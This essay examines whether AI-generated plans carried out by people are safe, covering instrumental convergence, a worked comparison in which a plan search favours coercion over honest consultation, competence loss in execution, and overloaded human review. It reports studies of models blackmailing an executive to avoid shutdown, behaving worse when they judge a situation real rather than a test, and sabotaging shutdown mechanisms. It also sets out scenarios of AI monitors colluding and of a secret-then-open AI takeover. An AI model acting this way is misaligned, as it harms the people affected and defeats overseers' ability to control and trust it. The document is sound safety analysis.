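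He also concedes that no AI could search as well as the time machine, which could in effect pick winning lottery numbers. He claims that a superintelligence would be efficient compared with people, meaning that if we can see a way to get a certain number of paperclips, it will find that way or a better one. If that is right, we can't count on it to overlook an ambush that we would have thought of. But being able to imagine an ambush doesn't make it the best option, and the superintelligence would choose it only if it were.

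Ngo asked why training should produce such a strong search when other kinds of system might also score well. Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how hard the developers optimize and whether their training method can optimize that hard. He said that difficult problems contain many smaller ones, and that training tends to find general patterns that solve all of them before it finds a separate solution for each.

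The chess oracle that recommends blackmailing the grandmaster with a hint about a trip to Madrid is a more ordinary case, since it needs only a planner with information about people. The commenter who proposed it in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* had set aside easier ways for the plan to go wrong, such as steps to arrange the match or to keep the player alive until it starts. Telling the oracle to find the plan most likely to work was still enough to produce the blackmail.

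Suppose, for illustration, that the oracle supplies perfect moves, but the player has a 1% chance of misplaying each of forty moves, and any slip loses the game. Chess alone then succeeds 67% of the time. If the blackmail hint either makes the grandmaster lose or gets the player disqualified, using it is the better plan when it works more than 67% of the time. If the player never slipped, chess alone would always succeed, so blackmail could not improve the chance of winning.

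Another commenter asked whether it is easier to solve a problem directly, with known-safe tactics and the resources at hand, or to gain power first. Anyone with enough resources for the problem solves it directly. The commenter thought the resources at hand would rarely be enough for anything really worth doing, but they are enough for house moves and for some harder jobs, such as designing a bridge for a client who has already paid for the steel.

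A planner can also include steps that add very little to its chance of success if it isn't penalized for them. One participant argued that an oracle with plenty of computing time would find a way to win at chess and then add measures to incapacitate the opponent before the match, since each would make victory slightly more certain. Penalizing the oracle heavily for its thinking wouldn't help, the participant said, because it would then recommend handing the job to an autonomous agent. A planner that accepted the first plan with a 95% chance of success would not need the extra measures. That remedy fits Ngo's point that a system can do a task very well without scheming, but it works only where plans without scheming can reach 95%.

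Taking away people's options also makes a plan easier to write. Someone in the same discussion suggested that written instructions might beat even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by steering the game into a line where his replies are forced, though another commenter was very confident that Carlsen would still crush a beginner. If an opponent has thirty possible replies at each of five moves, a full set of instructions has to cover about 24 million sequences, compared with 32 if the opponent has two possible replies each time. A planner that must write everything down in advance therefore benefits from limiting people's choices, even if it expects no resistance.

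In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how "tool AI", software that has no goals of its own and only finds solutions to problems, could be dangerous before anyone sees a plan. Sophisticated search software has to choose where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It may therefore begin by planning the search, and that plan might start with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. Bostrom concludes that it may be better to build an agent openly, so that the programmers can more easily see which criteria determine its output.

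In Bostrom's case the software carries out its own plan, so human execution gives no protection. But the software would need a way to act on the world besides printing an answer, and its internal search would have to consider such actions. A chess program, for example, manages its own thinking time without considering that someone might unplug it. In this passage Bostrom describes a possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

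In his fuller account of an AI takeover, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to that part of the book, the AI first prepares in secret and then acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. It starts in secret because people could still stop it if it showed its intentions too early.

### Subgoals that serve many goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to switch it off, try to copy itself to other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, because these actions would help it play and win. The idea that certain subgoals are useful for many different final goals is now called the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants to prove theorems and could use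 money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. Both are ordinary purchases, so the thesis alone doesn't imply that an AI will get its resources by harmful means.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned part of the thesis into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. For example, suppose an agent can end up either switched off or in one of three other states, which it can reach only by staying on. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. The "off" state gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is the best choice in the other eighteen, or three-quarters. If staying on led to 99 possible end states, it would be best in 99% of the assignments.

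The theorem extends this kind of counting to larger environments in which one choice keeps more options open than another. It rests on several assumptions:

- The agent acts optimally in an environment with a finite number of states. Turner and Tadepalli extended the approach to other kinds of decision-maker in 2022.
- The environment has the right symmetry, so that the larger set of options contains something equivalent to the smaller set.
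- For results about end states like the one above, the agent cares enough about the long run.
- "Most goals" means most ways of assigning rewards to states, with no assignment counting for more than another. Developers don't choose goals like that, and an agent with a high enough reward for being off will switch itself off.

The theorem also supports weaker conclusions about plans than it may seem to. Someone who asks for a plan has already fixed the goal, so we can't work out which plan will score highest by counting possible goals. And the agent in the theorem gains from keeping its options open, whereas ending the lease early closes options. Irreversible steps help because they stop other people from interfering, and the theorem treats other people as part of the environment. It gives a reason to expect steps like the spare van, but it doesn't show that a plan will include an ambush.

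### Objections from philosophers

Bales and colleagues stress that the subgoals on the usual list differ, so the argument for one may hold even if the argument for another fails. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several of them in *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), assuming an AI whose desires are picked at random. He found that rational choice favours options that leave less to chance and options that keep more choices available later, but he didn't find a similar bias towards acquiring resources. His paper criticises the thesis as a whole, but it supports the part that matters most here, because robustness steps leave less to chance. It doesn't settle whether those steps would add backups, such as spare vans, or restrict people, such as by confiscating their car keys.

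Peter Salib, a legal scholar, argues that an AI might not want to improve itself, because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. The same reasoning applies to some steps meant to protect a plan. A planner that recruits an accomplice to make sure the porters obey adds another person who can quit or reveal the plan, so the step may lower the plan's chance of success.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that safety will depend on the goals AI systems actually have, which human intentions and training methods will constrain. A subgoal that is useful for most possible goals could be useless for the ones these systems have. Bales and colleagues agree that the arguments would be better if they were based on the goals future systems are likely to have, and they make the same complaint about Gallow's random desires. This considerably strengthens the sceptics' case about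 written plans, because many of the things people ask for, like a house move, are things others will help with for a fair price.

Not all requests are like that, however. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined asking an AI to build a billion-dollar company that sells a real product in an established industry. The AI would have to outwit competitors, which the commenter thought would bring it close to realising that it could outwit people in general. The commenter added that an AI might realise this without being strong enough to win.

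Trained systems may also keep protective habits that their task doesn't require. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment by Shah and others (2022), who trained an AI to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields and kept picking them up in places without monsters, where this wasted effort. The habit was harmless, but nobody could have predicted it from the goal alone.

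Other critics question whether AI systems will have goals at all. That objection is weaker against the claim about plans, which needs only a search and a scoring rule. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems don't establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. He seems right, given how much the theorems' assumptions leave out. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming for plausibility rather than proof. This is a fair defence, but it concedes that the arguments don't prove their conclusion.

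### Honest consultation against coercion

Whether a search picks the ambush or the polite letter depends on how likely each is to succeed. Suppose the removal firm explains the whole plan to everyone involved. They agree with probability 0.85 and then accept each of ten steps with probability 0.97, so consultation succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.97¹⁰ = 0.63. Coercion, with the same numbers as plan B, takes hold with probability 0.8, and people then comply with each step with probability 0.99. It succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.72, so a planner that considers only the probability of success picks coercion.

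But if there is a 15% chance that someone exposes the coercion and that this ends the plan, the coercive plan's score falls to 0.61, slightly below the score for consultation. The two scores are equal when the chance of exposure is about 13%. The table shows how easily other changes can reverse the order.

| Situation | Consultation | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of exposure | 0.63 | 0.72 |
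| 15% chance of exposure | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The same, but everyone who agrees must receive a bonus worth 5% of the plan's value | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 15% chance of exposure, and people trust the firm enough to agree 95% of the time | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 15% chance of exposure, but only 10% agree once they know the whole plan | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The last row matters most for safety because it covers plans that people would reject if they understood them. For these plans, coercion is more than eight times as likely to succeed as consultation, so a search for plans that succeed will tend to select honest methods when the plan is harmless and dishonest ones when it is harmful. Watching a planner plan house moves is therefore a poor way to learn what it will do with a harmful goal.

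The risk of exposure also grows with the length of the plan, because each step is another chance for someone to talk. A 15% chance of exposure spread evenly over ten steps is about 1.6% per step. At that rate, coercion overtakes consultation at fifteen steps. At fifty steps, coercion succeeds 21% of the time and consultation 19%. Without the risk of exposure, coercion would succeed 48% of the time, so detection removes most of its advantage on long plans.

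These scores assume that the planner knows the real chance of exposure. If it estimates 5% when the real chance is 30%, it will give coercion a score of 0.69 when the true score is 0.51, and it will choose this harmful method even though the honest one works better. The optimizer's curse makes this mistake more likely, and people who discover a trick may react in ways that nobody modelled.

One remedy is to forbid coercion. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky doubted that rules can replace judgement about results, because a complicated world would require too many rules to manage. A ban on taking the porters' phones, for instance, wouldn't stop the software from choosing a depot with no signal. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, replied in a comment that rules are more about coordination than about getting the best result. He said people rightly prefer to deal with others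 who follow rules, because they are easier to trust, and will happily accept the "competence tax" that comes with this.

The example gives a rough estimate of how much the planner loses by giving up coercion. With no chance of exposure, the loss is about 0.10. If people trust a firm that never coerces anyone, and 95% of them agree to its plans as a result, the loss falls to a small 0.02 or so. But the planner will take this trust into account only if its score covers the firm's reputation as well as the current move.

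### How AI systems have treated people and opponents who might stop them

Simple AI systems rewarded only for winning have learned to remove an opponent's options. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2020), agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move, although they were never rewarded for locking anything. This was fair play in a game, but it is also a clear example of a search finding a step that prevents interference.

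Tests on language models address the worry about people more directly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave sixteen models from several developers harmless goals and access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read emails that revealed an executive's plan to shut it down and compromising information about him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

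The scenario was highly artificial. It gave the model the compromising information directly and left it few other ways to protect its position. In the comparison above, coercion scores best when consultation has little chance of working and the risk of exposure seems small, and both were true here. So the high rates show that these models would use coercion when a situation strongly favoured it, but they don't measure how often such situations occur.

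The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was being tested, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 7% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was playing along with an obvious fiction. It also suggests that tests may understate what a model does when it believes nobody is checking.

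*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. In some versions of the test, this happened in up to 97% of runs.

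Researchers at Google DeepMind objected in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues report, however, that some models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. Confusion about priorities therefore probably explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. That explanation is not very reassuring, since people often give planners ambiguous instructions.

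These language models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates can't be used as estimates for 2026 systems. Developers can train later models on the published scenarios, so a low rate on those tests might not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The tested models also acted directly, by sending an email or changing a file. A model that only writes plans would have to write the threat into the plan and find a person willing and able to carry it out.

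## What is lost when people carry out an AI's advice

*Competence loss* is the drop in results that occurs because the people carrying out a plan misunderstand it or lack the skill or resources for it, whatever the plan's aim. It is separate from refusal on moral or safety grounds, since it affects people who are doing their best to carry out the plan.

### How willing people get a plan wrong

Suppose the removal firm's schedule tells two porters to tilt a piano at the turn in the stairs. They may tilt it the wrong way, because the instruction doesn't give a direction. They may understand the instruction but not know how a piano's weight shifts on a staircase. That knowledge comes from moving pianos and is an example of *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people can't fully put into words. The job may need four porters when the firm has sent two. Or the porters may ignore the instruction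 and use the method that worked for a wardrobe last week.

If each of these four problems independently spoils one step in twenty, a step goes right 81% of the time, and all ten steps of a plan go right 13% of the time. Clearer writing can fix the misreadings but not the shortage of porters. If nobody ever misread a step and the other three problems stayed the same, the ten-step plan would still go right only 21% of the time. Porters who notice their mistakes and try again would do better than this, as would people carrying out any plan with feedback.

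*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) deals at length with the habit of falling back on what worked before. It covers teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal directly with the public. Pressman and Wildavsky had counted the agreements a programme needs before it can go ahead, whereas Lipsky studied what front-line workers do with a policy once it reaches them. These workers have huge caseloads, vague goals and too few resources, but considerable freedom in how they handle each case. They are supposed to treat people as individuals, but the job makes that impossible, so they develop routines. They ration their time, favour applicants with the qualities their organisation likes, and approve forms without really examining them. These shortcuts can turn a policy into something policymakers didn't intend, and Lipsky concludes that the workers are in effect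 making policy.

Overworked people cut corners in much the same ways, so a planner with records of their work could predict a good part of the loss from the changes he describes. The shortcuts also don't target the harmful parts of a policy, and only sometimes help the client. An official who approves forms without reading them will approve a harmful step as readily as a harmless one, so overwork weakens the checks on bad plans as well as spoiling good ones.

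Lipsky doesn't think the gap between policy and practice is inevitable, and says public managers have found ways to bring front-line work closer to their agencies' goals. The same methods would help carry out a harmful plan as well as a good one.

### Research ideas before and after experts tried them

The experiment that comes closest to an AI planner with human executors is by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a project on language models. Other experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher had three months, spent about 100 hours on average, and wrote up the results in a short paper. 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects out of ten. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew where an idea had come from. Reviewers in an earlier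 study had scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out, which allows a comparison of each idea's scores before and after execution.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
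| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on every scale. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of this loss probably didn't come from poor execution. Similar researchers carried out the human and AI ideas, and reviewers rated the two sets of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and code quality. If the researchers had generally carried out the work badly, the human ideas should have suffered too. Even if poor execution caused the whole 0.6-point fall in the human ideas' overall score and hurt the AI ideas equally, it would explain just under a third of the AI ideas' 2.0-point fall, and almost none of their fall in effectiveness. Poor execution could explain more if the AI ideas were harder to carry out well,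 but a simpler explanation is that they had looked better on paper than they were, since reviewers who saw only the written ideas often scored them on the assumption that the method would work. Overestimated plans are therefore a second cause of disappointing results.

The researchers made about three changes to each project, all to details of the experiments. In six of the AI projects, they replaced a planned study using human judges with automatic scoring, to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. Reviewers had praised one AI idea partly because it included ratings from native speakers of several languages, and a reviewer of the finished project then criticised it for having no human ratings. Leaving out all six projects didn't change the overall result. Still, Si and colleagues had asked both the system and the human experts for ideas feasible within three months,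 and the system was worse at judging what the researchers had the time and money to do.

Si and colleagues kept competence loss low by screening for capable researchers, checking their proposed changes, and banning substantial changes to the method. Most people who receive a plan have more freedom to change it and less skill than these researchers. The ideas were also all about prompting language models, so the result may not extend to projects that need equipment or large amounts of data.

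Of the 66 researchers who took on a project, 43 (65%) finished. Only one of the 23 who dropped out did so because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest left for personal reasons.

### Novices in a laboratory

Expert researchers can fill in much of what a plan leaves out, but novices can't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. The participants worked alone, with unlimited attempts, on five tasks that together modelled a difficult virology procedure. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

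Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial provides little evidence about the effect of AI help. The results are compatible with anything from AI help cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI help multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

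The researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI help made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. But other results suggest a modest benefit too. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. So AI help seems to have gotten people further through the work without enabling many more of them to finish it.

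Some of the trouble came from the advice. The models gave usable instructions for routine work but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. People with AI help made their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones. An expert might have caught the errors, but Hong and colleagues suggest that the novices didn't know enough to do so. A bad result could therefore come from the advice, the execution or both, and the trial can't fully separate them.

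Tacit knowledge also mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Everyone had four hours of training in using the models, but heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues suspect that getting good help from a model is a skill of its own. The plan was closed-loop, since participants could ask an adviser questions throughout the eight weeks, yet about 95% of them didn't complete it.

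Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. They were much too optimistic about both groups, which suggests that they underestimated how hard it is for novices to act on written advice, whether or not it comes from an AI.

The trial still isn't a safe guide to the worst that could happen, as Hong and colleagues warn. They point to newer biology software that makes fewer errors, and expect novices to get better at using AI. On the other hand, the work was easier than it would be outside the laboratory, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and the participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one project.

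### The same advice in different hands

Hong and colleagues found no type of participant for whom AI help made a clearly larger difference, but everyone in their trial was a novice. In an older experiment, whose participants varied more in skill, AI help affected some people very differently from others. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 business owners in Kenya and gave a random group of them an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4. The businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School.

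On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. In the published version of the study, the researchers conclude that the questions the owners asked and the advice they received don't seem to explain the difference. The two groups differed in which advice they carried out.

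Averages can therefore overstate how much protection competence loss gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the people who try a harmful plan are novices who complete it 5% of the time, and the rest are experts who complete it 60% of the time. The average completion rate is then 10.5%, but the experts account for more than half of the completed plans. A planner or malicious customer that can choose who does the work will choose the experts.

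Skilled people don't always gain the most. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Less experienced developers gained more, the reverse of the pattern in Kenya. One plausible reason is that the coding assistant suggests finished code where it belongs, so the developer has little left to interpret, while the business adviser left the owner to choose among suggestions and then carry them out. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, the skill people need to carry out an AI's advice depends on how much of the work the AI leaves undone, and AI systems now leave much less undone than they did during these experiments.

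Doctors are about as skilled as anyone who carries out an AI's advice, and they too have often failed to get the full benefit of a model. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, reviews several randomized trials. In one, by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional reference sources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and didn't clearly do better than GPT-4 alone.

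A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also on diagnosis, was more encouraging. AI help improved the results whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor did. Again, doctors and AI together didn't clearly beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also cites 2026 reviews in which AI-assisted doctors do better on average than unassisted ones on several diagnostic measures, though the effects vary widely and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

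An early diagnostic trial found no clear benefit from AI assistance and a later one did, which is weak evidence that the loss shrinks as models and ways of working improve. But the trials differed in more than the age of the model. They also measure something slightly different from a porter's mistakes, because a doctor who ignores an AI's suggestion may be using good judgement, and ignoring it is a loss only if the suggestion was right.

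### When people can't keep up

Even highly skilled people run out of time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how this limits software development, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. For someone who adopts all three, the effects are:

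| Measure of output | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes ready for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits goes with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code, put it together and launch the product. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

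To see what 0.25 implies, take a single stage of production, and suppose that AI output A and human effort H count equally in it. Both start at 1. The standard formula is then:

**output = [(A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)**

Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises output by 26%, and increasing A further adds almost nothing. After that, further gains must come almost entirely from people. If they put in 20% more effort, output rises to 51% above its starting level.

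The same limit would apply to plans. A planner could write a thousand plans in an afternoon, but an organisation with ten competent managers would carry out only about as many as they could handle.

Better tools haven't removed the bottleneck so far. Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside a developer raised them by 741% and 20%. The newer tools therefore delivered more finished software, but a smaller share of the extra code reached a release. This pattern challenges the view that competence loss will fade as AI improves. One answer is that these tools mostly sped up the early stages. Demirer and colleagues say the constraint could loosen if AI takes over more of the later stages or writes code that needs less review.

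Even some of the software that people finished made little difference. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. Three had noticeably more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed longer to find them.

These figures come from observation, so developers who adopt AI tools may differ from the others in ways the matching missed, although several checks found no sign of this. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and measure quality only indirectly. Some of the extra code may have been padding that more human effort could not have turned into a good product. The gap between 180% and 30% is therefore an upper limit on how much was lost to the shortage of human effort, at least for these developers.

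### Which plans competence loss stops

Much is often lost when people carry out an AI's plan, but how much depends on how hard the plan is to carry out, not on how harmful it is. More harmful plans can be harder or easier to carry out than less harmful ones.

When causing harm takes rare skill, as it does in a virology laboratory, novices will usually fail, which is valuable protection. But sometimes the harmful part of a plan is easier to carry out than the rest. Suppose a plan for a house move has the porters take a wall apart to get the piano out, and then rebuild it. Porters who have never built a wall will manage to take it apart but botch the rebuilding, so the house stays damaged. The sceptics' case is strongest for very difficult plans, such as those for fast whole-brain emulation that Bensinger had in mind, but customers would also be most careful to hire experts for those plans.

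A planner that takes its executors' skills into account can avoid much of the loss. Suppose one way of moving the piano works 95% of the time when done properly, but these porters can do it properly only 30% of the time. A plainer method works 80% of the time when done properly, and they can do it properly 90% of the time. If a botched method always fails, the first method succeeds 29% of the time (0.95 × 0.3) and the second 72% (0.8 × 0.9). An execution-blind planner chooses the first because it compares only the 95% and the 80%, while an execution-aware planner chooses the second.

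None of these experiments used advice selected in this way. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial could adapt to a participant's questions, but nobody had searched thousands of possible plans for the one these novices were most likely to finish. Most of the models in these experiments are also much less capable than those of late 2026. For both reasons, the measured losses are probably larger than they would be with an optimized plan today, but how much larger is unknown.

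The protection that comes from errors in execution may also be short-lived, because hardly anybody wants to keep it. Customers might value a worker who refuses to do something wrong, but not one who does the job badly. Developers will try to reduce these errors by making their systems explain things better, check photographs of the work and choose steps that users can manage.

If people remain the bottleneck, companies have a reason to hand the execution to machines as well. Si and colleagues recommend building AI agents that can carry out research ideas, because expert labour is expensive. A hospital that finds its doctors add nothing to an AI's diagnoses might question whether it needs them for that work. Suppose people complete a plan 30% of the time and a machine would complete it 80% of the time. A customer who switches to the machine gets more than two and a half times as many completed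 plans, but loses any chance that a person carrying out the plan would notice something wrong and warn someone.

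## Whether people notice and refuse harmful steps

People carrying out a plan may refuse or change steps they think are wrong or harmful. This *judgement filter* can stop a harmful step only if they first see the step, then understand what it will do, object to it and are free to refuse.

If each of the four conditions holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones hold, the filter stops a harmful step 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Giving everyone complete freedom to refuse would raise that to only 51%. If executors see only one in ten harmful steps, the filter can stop at most a tenth of them, however wise and brave the executors are.

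Extra people help if they judge separately. If any one of five porters can stop a step, and each independently has a 41% chance of doing so, they will stop it 93% of the time. But if all five have read the same reassuring explanation in the schedule, they will probably make the same mistake, so having five porters is hardly better than having one.

### Seeing the step

A planner can hide a step by dividing the work, but people who have too much to read can miss a step even when it isn't hidden. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 196,212 pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review.

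Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use raised output by 46%. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

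| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the company's code | 91% | 85% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that got no human review grew roughly ninefold. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by letting more work skip human review rather than by reviewing faster.

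Yet the company's measures of quality barely moved. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, and the share of *reverts*, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. We would expect this if the code was as sound as before, but also if it got worse while people examined it less, because people revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty and people later notice half of the faults. They undo 20 changes and 20 faults remain. If 80 changes are faulty and people notice only a quarter of the faults, they still undo 20 changes, but 60 faults remain. The merge rate has the same weakness, since reviewers who look half as hard at code with twice as many faults will reject about as much of it.

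Some of the evidence supports the more reassuring explanation. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but warn that their measures miss many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain.

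That conclusion seems right for accidental faults at this one company, but it applies less well to deliberate harm. If a planner loses points whenever people catch a step, its search will favour harmful steps that cause no visible fault, which nobody reverts.

### Understanding what the step does

Yudkowsky argues that people can't tell by inspecting a very advanced AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because the output takes effect through a world they only partly understand and the AI considers options they haven't thought of. He compares this to showing the complete design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who couldn't tell why the air comes out cold because the design relies on physics that nobody knew then. In his usual disaster scenario, an AI bribes or persuades someone to mix proteins in a beaker, and that person doesn't know what the steps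 are for or that an AI is behind the job.

Yudkowsky adds that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. This seems too strong, since mathematicians can follow proofs they would never have found. He is mainly concerned with plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he thinks people could not check any such plan.

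Barak and Edelman are more hopeful. They point out that a consistent theme of theoretical computer science is that checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a much simpler checker. For example, quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

Those undergraduates have teachers who want them to understand, and physicists had tested the theory before it reached the classroom. Checking is also easiest when the question is whether a plan achieves its stated aim. Anyone can add up the driving times in the removal firm's schedule and see that the van should arrive by Sunday. To confirm that the schedule harms nobody, they would have to think about the landlord, the neighbours and anyone else it might affect. One phone call to the landlord would expose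 the ambush, but only if somebody thought to make it. Harm is easy to confirm once someone points it out, but finding it may take as much searching as writing the plan did.

Another AI could do some of the searching for harmful steps. Barak and Edelman suggest that systems with only short-term goals could monitor other AIs. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to make deals with one another at people's expense, so an AI asked to check a dangerous design might approve it in return for a share of the gains. His objection applies mainly to checkers about as capable as the planner. If checking is easier than planning, a much weaker system might check well enough and be less able to make such a deal.

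Barak and Edelman also doubt that people would follow a plan they couldn't understand, and they imagine two ways for a company to use AI. An *AI adviser* suggests decisions, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how each would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An *AI chief executive* chooses a long-term strategy whose individual steps needn't bring measurable progress. The strategy has no compact explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of possible replies. The company would benefit only if it followed the strategy for years on trust. Barak and Edelman think savvy boards are unlikely to do this, given how much people disagree even about the performance of human chief executives.

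The argument that people will notice and refuse harmful steps is a good one for plans that need a visible sacrifice. If an AI recommends closing the company's best factory and can't say why, most directors will refuse. The argument is much weaker when every step looks profitable. An AI adviser could recommend forty decisions over ten years, each with a sound explanation, that together leave the company unable to operate without the AI. The directors would have understood every decision without considering their combined effect.

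Trust can also grow with experience. Chess players follow a computer's moves because it wins, even when they don't know the reasons for them, and a board might come to treat an AI chief executive the same way after five profitable years. Those years would be evidence that its strategies make money, but not that they are harmless.

So the two sides are right about different plans:

| Kind of plan | Can people check that it works? | Can people check that it is harmless? |
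|---|---|---|
| Familiar steps with measurable results, such as a house move | Usually | Usually, if they know whom it affects |
| A long strategy without a compact explanation | Only by following it | They can judge single steps, but not the whole |
| A design that relies on science nobody knows yet | Only by testing it | Only by testing it, and perhaps not even then |

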